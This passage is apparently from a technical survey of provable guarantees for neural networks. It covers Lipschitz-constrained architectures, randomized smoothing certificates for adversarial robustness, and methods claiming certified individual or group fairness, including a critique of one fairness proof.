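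The toy network for |x| shows the loss. Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), which is √2 times as long as x, so a 1-Lipschitz version must use (x/√2, −x/√2). After the ReLUs, one entry is |x|/√2 and the other is 0. If the last layer weights both entries equally, each weight can be at most 1/√2, so the output is |x|/2, which has half the permitted slope. Anil and colleagues prove that if a network has ReLUs or similar units, its layers have a Euclidean constant of at most 1, and its output has slope 1 almost everywhere, then it can only compute a linear function. No rearrangement of the toy network can therefore produce the full |x| within these limits.

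They replace the ReLU with GroupSort, which divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders the values, so none are lost. In the example, sorting the pair gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 turn this into |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. LipNeXt's absolute values have the same effect, because the larger of a and b is (a + b + |a − b|)/2. Hu and colleagues show that sorting in pairs is equivalent to rotating the values, taking absolute values on half the channels and rotating back.

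Anil and colleagues trained networks with 512 inputs and seven layers to fit cone-shaped functions of slope 1. On a scale where a perfect fit scores 1, ReLU networks scored 0.49, networks that sort their activations in pairs scored 0.88, and networks that sort whole layers scored 1.00. They also trained digit classifiers whose Lipschitz constant could be as high as 10. The ReLU network reached only about 8. In the most tightly constrained networks, about a tenth of the ReLUs were always on, so they did not widen the range of functions the network could represent.

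Anil and colleagues also prove that sorting networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a bounded region. For any two points, a linear 1-Lipschitz function can match the target at both. Sorting a pair of numbers gives their maximum and minimum, and taking maximums and minimums of enough of these linear functions approximates the target across the region. But the proof applies only to weights limited in a norm other than the Euclidean one, so it does not cover the orthogonal matrices that work best in practice. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for networks with several outputs, which include most classifiers.

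*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a similar result for ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The simplest case is x − 2 · max(0, x), which equals −|x| and has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero.

A sorting network may still have to be impractically large to approximate a function well. González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) show in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks* that, for functions of q inputs with bounded second derivatives, halving the error multiplies the number of parameters needed by about 2^(q/2), which is close to optimal. The factor is 32 for ten inputs and about 10^462 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. This growth applies to the hardest functions of that kind, and the constraint doesn't cause it. When estimating such functions from noisy data, constrained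 sorting networks learn at the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

### Any boundary, but not any margin

A classifier needs less than this, because only the sign of its score, or the order of its scores, affects the label. Besides the rescaling argument from the opening section, Béthune and colleagues prove a stronger result for two classes. For any boundary between the classes, let f(x) be the signed distance from x to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x by s changes this distance by at most s, so f is 1-Lipschitz however jagged the boundary is. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the outline of a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners on ever smaller scales.

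With a single score, the certified radius is |f(x)|, which for this f equals the distance from x to the nearest input with the other label. No method can certify a larger radius for a classifier with the same boundary. If an image has a small radius under this f, it is because the boundary passes close to the image, not because of the Lipschitz constraint.

A network still has to learn a suitable boundary, and the usual loss makes this difficult. Suppose two images of different classes are 0.5 apart. A 1-Lipschitz score can differ by at most 0.5 between them, so if their margins are equal, the best possible scores are 0.25 and −0.25. The loss on each image is then ln(1 + e^(−0.25)) ≈ 0.58, barely below the 0.69 for a score of 0. Training can reduce the total loss more by widening margins that are already large than by classifying such close pairs correctly. Multiplying the score by 20 inside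 the loss reduces the loss on each image to 0.007, so separating the pair lowers the total loss much more than before.

This multiplier, which Béthune and colleagues call the temperature, controls the balance between accuracy and robustness. At high values, training approaches the greatest possible accuracy on the training data but needs more data to generalise. At very low values, it maximises the average certified radius, counting the radius of a wrong answer as negative. Béthune and colleagues construct pairs of non-overlapping classes on which a classifier trained this way is wrong almost half the time. LipNeXt's loss addresses the same problem by requiring a lead large enough for up to 1.5 times the target radius.

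In theory, therefore, any accuracy lost to a Lipschitz constraint in classification comes from the margins and from how the classifier is fitted. For large robustness radii, some loss may be unavoidable, because a boundary between two nearby images of different classes cannot be far from both.

### Voting on noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtain Euclidean certificates without constraining the network at all. They start with any classifier, add random noise to every colour value of an image, and have the classifier label many noisy copies. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier returns the label with the most votes. If a label's share of the votes is p > ½, the answer stays the same within the radius

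r = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and the radius is about 0.64.

To prove this, Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier would be the worst, given that label A receives a share p at image x. An attacker who moves the image in some direction wants as many of A's votes as possible to disappear. The worst classifier turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to that direction, at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After a move of length s, A's share is

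Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers it from 90% to about 75%. It reaches 50% exactly when s = σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p loses votes at most this fast, so the certificate holds for all of them. It is also the best possible one that uses only p, because the base classifier might really have that flat boundary. (Earlier researchers had derived a smaller radius from differential privacy.)

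Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz limit, but it does so through averaging rather than through the weights, as LipNeXt does. Brau and colleagues point out that Φ⁻¹(p), as a function of the image, is always 1/σ-Lipschitz.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of an image to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p. The limit exceeds the true p with probability at most α = 0.001. On one graphics card, this took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Certifying all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take 64 days at that speed, and they certified only 500.

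The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n votes agree, the lower limit on p is α^(1/n), which is below 1. With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies. A larger σ allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, standard accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

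### Results on ImageNet

With a ResNet-50 as the base classifier, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at r = 0.5, 37% at r = 1, 19% at r = 2 and 12% at r = 3. LipNeXt, published seven years later and with about 80 times as many parameters, certifies 22.4% at r = 1. It certifies 41.2% at r = 36/255, where the smoothed network certifies at least 49%, because any image certified at r = 0.5 is also certified at smaller radii. The sample of 500 images gives a margin of error of about four points either way, too small to change which network certifies more images.

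Hu and colleagues leave smoothing out of their result tables because its guarantee is only probabilistic and its certificates take a lot of computation. The second objection is more serious. On the first, they consider an error rate of even 0.1% unacceptable in security-critical uses, and write that reducing it takes many more noisy copies. But the formula for unanimous votes suggests that more copies aren't needed. With 100,000 copies, lowering the error rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the largest radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy hardly depends on α.

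Later work has improved the base classifier. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images, since an ordinary network performs poorly with so much noise. Denoised smoothing instead puts a noise-removing model in front of an ordinary classifier. Diffusion models, the image generators that learn by removing noise, do this very well. In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of ImageNet images at r = 0.5 with an existing diffusion model and classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still describes the approach as state of the art and builds on it.

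Denoising does not always certify the most images. The cleaned images differ somewhat from the ones the classifier trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this problem. In its results for handwritten digits at σ = 0.25 and r = 0.75, plain smoothing certifies 69.0% of images, smoothing with an existing diffusion model certifies 90.2%, and SmoothMix, which trains the base classifier specially for smoothing, certifies 96.9%.

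### Many pixels

Smoothing works less well when an attacker may change every pixel. A guarantee within Euclidean distance r covers arbitrary changes to all d colour values only up to r/√d each. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so r = 1 protects against a change of about two thirds of one level in each value. Protecting against changes of eight levels would require r = 12.2. With 100,000 noisy copies, the noise would then need a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white.

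Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would suit other kinds of perturbation. In 2020, Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that this fails for boxes, where each pixel can change by up to a fixed amount. With any kind of noise, the noise per pixel must grow in proportion to √d, where d is the number of pixels, if the guarantee has to hold for every base classifier.

Higher resolution partly compensates, because larger images tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise. The larger image can therefore take four times the σ, which quadruples the Euclidean radius. But √d also quadruples, so the permitted change per pixel stays the same.

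### Paying in training or at each prediction

A Lipschitz network cannot use attention or ordinary convolutions, and it needs many more parameters, much more training data, or both. Once it is trained, every prediction, including those on new images, comes with a certificate that takes only a single run of the network and a subtraction to compute. An interval-trained network still needs a verifier for each prediction.

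Smoothing works with almost any classifier, including transformers, so it can benefit from progress in ordinary image recognition, but each certificate takes about 100,000 runs of the classifier. A LipNeXt model with two billion parameters is much slower to run than a ResNet-50, but not 100,000 times slower, so certifying an image with it takes less computation than smoothing a ResNet-50.

Smoothing takes less computation for users who want only the label and not the radius within which it is provably stable. With 100 noisy copies of each image, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and labelled 65% correctly. It declined to answer on 12% of images because the vote was too close, but on only 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can make the classifier decline often, even within that radius, by moving an image to where the vote is nearly tied.

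## A training method meant to guarantee individual fairness

Zhang and Sun's *Correct-By-Construction*, which appeared at the programming-languages conference OOPSLA in October 2025, describes how to train a network so that a person's race, sex or age never changes its answer. The guarantee is meant to cover every possible person at once, whereas a Lipschitz network or a smoothed classifier certifies one prediction at a time. On the project's web page, Zhang and Sun say that training keeps the network fair "at every step", so nobody has to verify it afterwards.

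They divide each input into a sensitive attribute s and the remaining features x. A network f is individually fair if

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂)

for every possible x and every pair of values s₁ and s₂. Here f(x, s) is the label that the network assigns, such as "good credit risk".

### Start fair, then scramble the attribute

The first of the method's two steps is to find a starting network that is provably fair, even if it is useless. Zhang and Sun use very small random weights, for example e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00005 with a random sign, because a network with all weights set to zero would be fair but can hardly learn. They then run the verifier Fairify on the result.

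The second step is to train the network while randomly altering s. The technique, randomised response, comes from surveys with embarrassing questions. If s has k possible values, the algorithm keeps the true value with probability e^γ/(e^γ + k − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random. With γ = 0, all values are equally likely, so the altered attribute contains no information about the person.

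Zhang and Sun's argument that training preserves fairness requires every parameter to meet at least one of two conditions on the gradient of the network's score with respect to that parameter. The first is that the gradients for the different values of s add up to zero, so the parameter should not change. The second is that the gradients are the same for every s, so changing the parameter raises or lowers everyone's score equally. The randomisation is supposed to bring about the first condition, and they solve for γ to achieve it.

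### Results on six datasets

The experiments used networks with five hidden layers of 64, 32, 16, 8 and 4 units. The six datasets concern income (Census), bank customers' response to marketing (Bank), credit risk (Credit), reoffending (Compas), patient mortality (Health) and passing the bar exam (Law). Zhang and Sun compared their method with ordinary training and three rivals:

- LCIFR, from Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, certifies that similar people get the same label.
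- A method that Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, developed limits how far the scores of two similar people can differ.
- U-DIF gives a guarantee for populations that resemble the training data.

To measure fairness, they changed the sensitive attribute of each test person and checked whether the label changed. The table gives the percentage of people whose label stayed the same, and the accuracy:

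| Dataset (attribute) | Fair, ordinary | Fair, LCIFR | Fair, Zhang and Sun | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LCIFR | Accuracy, Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census (gender) | 96.36 | 100 | 100 | 83.30 | 83.10 | 83.23 |
| Bank (age) | 84.19 | 99.94 | 100 | 89.00 | 88.50 | 88.51 |
| Credit (age) | 88.50 | 100 | 100 | 75.50 | 74.50 | 75.50 |
| Compas (race) | 90.11 | 100 | 100 | 72.53 | 66.37 | 67.75 |
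| Health (gender) | 64.10 | 99.10 | 100 | 80.70 | 80.90 | 80.70 |
| Law (gender) | 25.60 | 51.10 | 100 | 84.41 | 84.40 | 84.40 |

The method lost more than half a percentage point of accuracy only on Compas. U-DIF and the method of Benussi and colleagues were much less accurate there, at 55.4% and 56.0%. Training on Census for 100 passes took 122 seconds, about 2% longer than ordinary training, while LCIFR took 497 seconds.

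The low fairness figures for Law may be misleading. Ruoss and colleagues had published the same two percentages for this dataset, 25.6 and 51.1, as the share of people for whom they could certify equal treatment when both race and gender vary. Someone without a certificate may still be treated equally. Zhang and Sun, however, present the numbers as measured fairness for gender alone and conclude that LCIFR treats 2,191 people unfairly. The 64.1% for ordinary training on Health also matches a certified share in the earlier paper. If the numbers come from that paper, the rival methods are fairer than the table suggests.

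### What Fairify checked

Fairify proved all six starting networks fair, taking 2 to 38 minutes for each, but it had proved none of the 25 trained classifiers fair. Zhang and Sun take this contrast as a sign that fairness is easier to establish before training.

The starting networks were probably easy to verify because they give everyone the same label. Their accuracy is 75.4% on Census, 55.6% on Compas, 68.0% on Health and 73.7% on Law. Always giving the more common label would produce exactly these accuracies on the test sets that Ruoss and colleagues describe. Tiny weights make a constant label likely, because the input's influence fades from layer to layer until the constant added at the end decides the label. The first step therefore starts from something like the constant classifier of the opening section, and the guarantee depends entirely on the second step.

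Zhang and Sun considered their trained networks already proved fair, so they checked them only on the test data and did not run Fairify on them. They found no violation among 6,512 people from the Census data, which implies with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 2,000 people from the same population would get a different label. For Credit, with 200 test people, the limit is about one in 67. The definition requires fairness over the whole input space, which neither figure covers. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, searched networks systematically for violations and found some that ordinary testing had missed, including in models retrained to reduce bias.

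### A network that becomes unfair in one step

The claim that the trained networks are fair everywhere therefore depends on the proof. A very small network shows where it fails. Let s be 1 or −1, let x be a single other feature, and let the network have one hidden unit

h = ws + ux

and the score vh. It approves an applicant if the score is above 0. Start with w = u = 1 and v = 0. Everybody's score is 0, so nobody is approved and the network is fair.

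The gradient of the score with respect to v is h = ws + ux. If training replaces s with 1 or −1 with equal probability, ws averages out to zero but ux remains. So if x helps to predict the right answer, the first training step moves v away from 0. The other two weights, w and u, stay the same in this step because their gradients, vs and vx, are 0.

Suppose v becomes 0.1. The score is now 0.1(s + x), and flipping s changes it by 2vw = 0.2. If two applicants both have x = 0.5, the one with s = 1 scores 0.15 and the one with s = −1 scores −0.05. The network approves the first and rejects the second, although they differ only in the sensitive attribute.

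Theorem 3.4 of the paper avoids this case by adding a condition. Any unit that does not depend on s, even though a unit feeding into it does, must have an average gradient of zero for every x. The output here is such a unit when v = 0. The average gradient for v is ux, so u would have to be 0. The hidden unit would then ignore x, and on average training would never change any of the three weights. Choosing another γ doesn't help, because it changes the average of s to some number m, and wm + ux can't be zero for every x unless u = 0.

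Proposition 3.5, the final guarantee, drops this condition. It states that any fair network stays fair under the training algorithm, which the example contradicts.

The change in score affects everybody, but the label changes only for people with |ux| < |w|, here those with x between −1 and 1. If no applicant could have such an x, the labels would still meet the definition, so the example does not show that the networks in the experiments are unfair. Later training steps also tend to shrink w, because a randomly altered s is useless for prediction and relying on it raises the average loss. This may well be why no label changed on the test data. But unless w reaches zero, an applicant close enough to the threshold can still get a different label.

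### Expected or guaranteed

The proof has other gaps even where the gradient conditions hold. It treats the score as a linear function of the parameters, which is only approximately true for a small step. For example, the score could be a + b + s·a·b, with a and b both starting at 0. Both gradients are then 1 for any s, so the second condition holds. But if a step moves both parameters to 0.1, the score is 0.21 for s = 1 and 0.19 for s = −1. Training consists of thousands of steps, and the proof does not bound the accumulated error.

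Theorem 3.4 also establishes only that the updated network "is expected to be individually fair", since the gradients cancel on average over the random values of s. A real training step uses a limited sample of these values, so the gradients rarely cancel exactly. Zhang and Sun bound the probability of a large deviation and note that a larger sample reduces it. This bound could support a probabilistic guarantee with a tolerance, but they use "guaranteed" in Proposition 3.5 without stating a probability or a tolerance.

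There is another mismatch at the start, where the proof about training assumes that the *scores* do not depend on s, but Fairify proves this only for the *labels*. A network with tiny random weights can give everybody the same label even though its scores differ slightly with s.

### Leaving the attribute out

The easier alternative mentioned earlier, withholding s from the network, satisfies the definition exactly for any parameters and training algorithm. It needs no verifier or special starting point.

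Leaving out s also doesn't rule out any fair model. If f(x, s) is the same for every s, fixing s at any value s₀ gives a function of x alone that produces the same labels. So the most accurate model without s is as accurate as the most accurate model that meets the definition.

Zhang and Sun did not include this method in their comparison, but their results show how accurate a close variant would be. The variant gives one of their trained networks the same fixed value of s for everyone. Changing s altered no label in the test data, so the network's test predictions and accuracy would stay the same, for example 83.23% on Census. The modified network would also satisfy the definition for every possible input. Individual fairness can therefore be guaranteed by construction here with almost no loss of accuracy, but the guarantee comes from the structure of the model and not from randomised training.

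### When other features stand in for the attribute

The usual objection to leaving s out is that other features may reveal it. *Fairness Through Awareness* calls this redundant encoding and cites a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male Facebook friends to predict whether he was interested in men. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank whose model is not given applicants' skin colour but learns that people from a certain postcode often default. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, the bank's decisions will too.

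Suppose 90% of group A and 10% of group B live in the northern half of a city, and a model approves exactly the applicants who live there. The model approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, but it is perfectly fair by Zhang and Sun's definition because changing only an applicant's group never changes the decision.

The objection applies equally to their method, which randomises s and leaves the postcode unchanged. A training method cannot overcome the objection by satisfying this definition more reliably, because every model that satisfies the definition depends only on the remaining features, including the postcode. The dispute is therefore about whether the definition is strong enough. Under group fairness, the subject of the next section, the difference in approval rates would be a violation.

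Removing every feature that correlates with s could discard relevant information, since a feature can be both a proxy for s and relevant to the decision. Developers first need to know how much the features reveal about s. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) measure this by how well a second model can predict s from all the other features together. In their experiments, proxies were especially harmful when the training labels were biased against a group.

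In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, tests features one at a time for whether they reveal membership in a group. An average correlation can miss a feature that identifies only some members, so Sharma looks for any range of values in which the group is unusually concentrated. The threshold for concentration depends on the group's size. Evidence strong enough to raise a group's share from 50% to 95% would raise a share of 3% to only 37%, so a fixed threshold of 95% would overlook many proxies for small groups. Sharma then adjusts the revealing feature, which preserved more predictive accuracy than deleting it. The test does not detect features that reveal the group only in combination.

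### Similar treatment for similar people

*Fairness Through Awareness* proposes a stronger definition to handle proxies. Someone specifies a distance d(x, y) between any two people for the task at hand, and their outcome probabilities may differ by at most that distance. This is a Lipschitz condition on people instead of images. If the distance treats two equally creditworthy applicants from different postcodes as close, the classifier must give them similar outcome probabilities. The paper suggests that a regulator or civil rights organisation could propose the distance, but describes justifying one as among the hardest parts of the approach.

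Benussi and colleagues tested networks trained without sensitive features against a definition of this kind, using a distance learned from data that accounts for how features vary with the sensitive ones. For two people 0.25 apart, the certified limit on the difference between their scores, which range from 0 to 1, was above 0.5, too high to rule out different labels. Training with an optimiser that searches for the similar person treated most differently lowered this limit by several orders of magnitude, but took about three hours per network.

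LCIFR replaces the distance with a yes-or-no rule for whether two people are similar. For example, two people might count as similar if all their categorical attributes except race are equal and their numerical ones differ by at most a set amount. An encoder network turns each person's data into a list of 20 numbers and learns to give similar people nearby lists. A classifier learns to give nearby lists the same label. For each person, a solver then computes a box that contains the encodings of everyone similar to them and checks whether the classifier's label is the same throughout the box. If so, all those people get the same label.

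The next table shows the results for a rule that ignores certain categorical attributes and also allows small differences in numerical ones, such as about four years of age in the Census data. The figures are percentages of test cases, and Crime, a dataset not used by Zhang and Sun, concerns communities instead of people:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, LCIFR | Certified, ordinary | Certified, LCIFR |
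|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 83.3 | 81.3 | 47.5 | 97.6 |
| Credit | 76.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 | 95.5 |
| Compas | 65.6 | 63.7 | 30.9 | 75.6 |
| Crime | 84.4 | 81.5 | 6.2 | 63.3 |
| Health | 80.7 | 80.7 | 24.7 | 97.3 |
| Law | 84.4 | 84.5 | 11.6 | 28.9 |

Zhang and Sun criticise LCIFR because its guarantee is local, covering one person and those similar to them. But when the similarity rule allows small numerical differences, no useful classifier can be fair to everyone, because nearly identical applicants on either side of the threshold get different labels. No useful classifier can be robust at every input for the same reason. Under such a rule, a developer can obtain only individual certificates, and every new applicant needs another one. Ruoss and colleagues report that each certificate takes 0.02 to 1.23 seconds on average.

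If the rule ignores only categorical attributes and allows no numerical differences, LCIFR offers little advantage over leaving those attributes out. It certified 51.1% of people in the Law dataset, whereas leaving them out would cover everyone. LCIFR also doesn't deal with proxies automatically, because someone has to specify in the rule which differences in postcode or income to disregard.

A developer who already has a trained network can repair it instead. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ProF, a tool that starts with a set of people whom the network treats unfairly. ProF uses interval bounds to make the network's internal values more alike for each person and everyone similar to them. A solver then changes the last layer so that each person provably receives the same label as everyone similar to them. On average, this reduced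 unfairness by 93% across the entire input space, but the proof covers only the people in that set and those similar to them.

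## Group fairness guaranteed by a statistical test

Group fairness limits how much a model's average outcomes or errors may differ between groups of people. These averages cover everyone the model will apply to, and developers cannot observe them all. But they can estimate the averages from a sample, and statistical theory gives a limit on how far off the estimates are likely to be.

In *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues turned this idea into a way of designing learning algorithms. *Science* published a version of the work in 2019. The user chooses a measure of undesirable behaviour, a limit for it and a failure probability α. The probability that the algorithm returns a model exceeding the limit must be at most α. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

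In one of their examples, a gap between groups arises without biased data. Applicants in group A have an average aptitude of 1 and those in group B of −1, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An employer sees only a résumé score, which is the aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate prediction is two thirds of the score, because noisy scores should be pulled towards the overall average of 0. The average prediction is ⅔ for group A, which is ⅓ too low, and −⅔ for group B, which is ⅓ too high. The predictor therefore favours group B by ⅔, although group membership is not one of its inputs. It would remain the best predictor even with unlimited data.

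### Search, test, then release or refuse

Their algorithm for linear regression splits the records at random and searches 20% of them for a candidate, the most accurate model that it predicts will pass a later test. Because a model can look fairer on the records used to choose it than it really is, the search applies a stricter version of the test. The algorithm then tests the candidate once on the other 80%. It returns the model if an upper bound on the undesirable behaviour is within the limit, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

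The upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be independent measurements within a range of width b, with true average μ and sample average Z̄. Then for any t > 0,

Pr[μ ≥ Z̄ + t] ≤ e^(−2nt²/b²).

To prove this, take any s > 0. The probability that the deviations μ − Zᵢ add up to at least nt is at most the expected value of e^(s · their sum), divided by e^(snt). Because the measurements are independent, the expected value is a product of n factors, and each factor is at most e^(s²b²/8). Choosing s = 4t/b² gives the inequality.

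Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for t gives the test. With probability at least 1 − α, the true average is below

Z̄ + b√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

Suppose the measure has a range of 1, the limit is 0.05, the measured value is 0.03 and α = 0.05. With 1,000 test records, the upper bound is 0.03 + 0.039 = 0.069, so the algorithm rejects the model. With 10,000 records, the bound is 0.042 and the model passes. At this measured value, passing requires at least 3,745 records.

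The algorithm measures the gap between two groups by pairing each person in the test data from one group with someone from the other and subtracting their values. Since the gap could favour either group, the algorithm tests both directions, using α/2 for each.

A candidate whose true value exceeds the limit can pass only if the computed bound falls below that true value, which happens with probability at most α. This holds however the search found the candidate, because the search did not use the test records. The test uses only the model's outputs, so testing a network with billions of parameters takes no more records than testing a linear model.

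The guarantee limits an unfair candidate's chance of passing to 5%, but it does not mean that 95% of released models are fair. If every candidate were unfair, up to 5% would still pass, and all released models would be unfair. The 5% limit also doesn't hold overall if a developer keeps trying new candidates until one passes. If twenty unfair candidates each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would pass 64% of the time. A developer testing several candidates on the same records can correct for this by dividing α by the number of candidates.

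### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tried the method on records of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Each algorithm used nine entrance-exam scores to predict a student's average grade over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. They measured fairness by the difference between women's and men's average prediction errors, with a limit of 0.05 and α = 0.05. They trained each algorithm on all students but one, predicted that student's grade, and repeated this for every student.

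Ordinary linear regression, a small neural network and a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) all favoured men, by 0.27 to 0.28 grade points. The Seldonian algorithm reduced the difference to 0.03, in favour of women, but its average error was slightly higher. Ordinary regression with a penalty on the difference reduced it to 0.04 at best, but a penalty one tenth as strong left it at 0.26. A user would have to find the right strength by experiment and would still have no guarantee of fairness.

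The Seldonian algorithm returned a model in all 43,303 runs. This is weak evidence about its failure rate, because any two runs used training data from almost the same students.

The experiment also used Student's t-test, which is weaker than Hoeffding's test. It estimates the spread of the measurements from the data and assumes that their average follows a bell curve. That assumption is nearly true for large samples, so the failure probability is only approximately α, and Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian".

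The algorithm would have rejected every model if it had used Hoeffding's inequality. Its test set would have contained 34,642 students, or at most 17,321 pairs of a woman and a man. Since grades run from 0 to 4, the difference between two students' prediction errors has a range of at least 8, whatever the model predicts. The margin is therefore at least 8√(ln 40/(2 · 17,321)) ≈ 0.083. This alone exceeds the limit, so a model would be rejected even if the measured difference were zero.

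On the résumé problem, with a limit of 0.1, the Hoeffding version needed about 500,000 records to return a model more than half the time, while the t-test version needed about 1,500. In 2,000 independent trials at each data size, the Hoeffding version never returned a model that broke the limit, and the t-test version returned one less than 5% of the time.

### A guarantee for every later classifier

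Each of these algorithms gives a guarantee for one model on one task. An organisation that shares data with others can't know which models they will train. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee that covers all of those models. Its encoder replaces each person's record with a simplified one, and the organisation shares only the simplified records. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people into a limited number of cells using questions such as whether they are older than 24. Everyone in a cell gets the same simplified record, so a later classifier cannot tell them apart.

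Suppose three cells contain 50%, 30% and 20% of group A, and 30%, 30% and 40% of group B. A classifier can only choose which cells to approve. Approving only the third accepts 20% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. No other choice produces a larger gap, so this is the limit for every classifier and every task.

A developer can estimate these shares by counting people. But an ordinary neural encoder gives almost everyone a different list of numbers, and a classifier might recognise group B by a pattern that no sample reveals. Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020) prove in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* that if an encoder never gives two different people the same representation, there are populations in which the representation reveals everyone's group but an audit based on any finite sample fails to detect it. Adding random noise to the representation is another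 way to make a certificate possible.

FARE computes limits on the group shares in each cell, then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the average over all cells. The failure probabilities of the steps add up to 5%. More cells preserve more information but leave fewer people in each, which loosens the bound. When building the tree, FARE therefore favours questions that separate the labels without separating the groups.

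On the Health dataset, with age as the sensitive attribute, a network trained on FARE's records reached 79.3% accuracy with a measured gap of 26.2 percentage points, below the certified limit of 39.1. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same records, half of them to be as unfair as possible. Some were more unfair than the first network, but all stayed below the certified limit. On their datasets, FARE's best accuracy was at most 1.5 points below that of a classifier trained on the original records.

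They also reused Health representations for five new tasks, each predicting whether a patient belongs to a certain group of medical conditions. The table compares FARE with the most accurate of three methods without certificates. Each accuracy is the highest that the method reached with a measured gap of at most 20 points:

| Condition group (dataset code) | Accuracy, best uncertified method (%) | Accuracy, FARE (%) | FARE's certificate (points) |
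|---|---|---|---|
| MIS | 79.8 | 79.3 | 73 |
| NEU | 76.6 | 73.2 | 72 |
| ART | 78.3 | 74.4 | 55 |
| MET | 75.0 | 69.8 | 48 |
| MSC | 73.0 | 67.4 | 48 |

FARE loses up to 5.6 points of accuracy, and its certificates are far above the measured gaps. The difference arises partly because the bounds are loose and partly because the certificate covers the most unfair classifier anyone could train, while the gap is measured on a classifier trained for accuracy. Requiring a measured gap of at most 5 points lowered the certificate to 12 points on the last three tasks, where accuracy was 69.5%, 66.1% and 63.0%.

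Each certificate, taken on its own, is valid with 95% confidence. That confidence no longer applies if a developer computes many certificates on the same data and publishes only the lowest. For the same reason, a Seldonian algorithm can't keep testing new candidates on the same data.

### Choosing the limit in advance

FARE calculates a limit from the data, whereas FRG lets the user set the limit and α beforehand, then returns either an encoder or "No Solution Found". *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (Luo, Hoag and Thomas, 2023) bases the original version of FRG on mutual information, which measures how much the representation reveals about a person's group. If it reveals little enough, no classifier using it can treat the groups very differently.

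This test was much too strict. To guarantee a gap of at most 20 points on income data, the mutual information had to be below about 0.0044, less than 1% of its value if everyone's sex were fully known. The resulting gaps were close to zero, and predictions were relatively poor. For a limit of 8 points, the researchers therefore allowed 0.32, over 70 times as much information even though the limit was tighter. The gaps usually stayed within the limit, but the formal guarantee no longer applied.

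Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the test in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. They train an adversary, a second model that guesses each person's group from the representation, and apply a t-test to the gap in its guesses. In experiments on three datasets, six rival methods either broke the limit in at least 10% of runs or predicted less well than FRG. But the guarantee assumes the best possible adversary, which ordinary training may not find, and a better adversary could reveal a larger gap. FARE doesn't need this assumption because it has a finite number of cells, and the group shares in each cell determine the best guess.

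### Construction or verification

A Seldonian algorithm counts as construction, even though its safety test resembles verification, because the guarantee covers the whole procedure. Unlike Boetius and colleagues' verifier, the test uses a sample of real people instead of an assumed distribution of applicants, but it can be wrong with probability α.

FARE also restricts the structure of every later classifier, but the value of its certificate still comes from a statistical test. An outsider can't tell from a model's parameters whether it passed such a test. However, an outsider with suitable records can test the model again, because group fairness, unlike differential privacy, is a property of the finished model and the population.

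An algorithm that always answers "No Solution Found" satisfies the fairness guarantee trivially, much like the constant classifier, because it never releases an unfair model. Users therefore also need to know how often an algorithm returns a model.

### When the population changes

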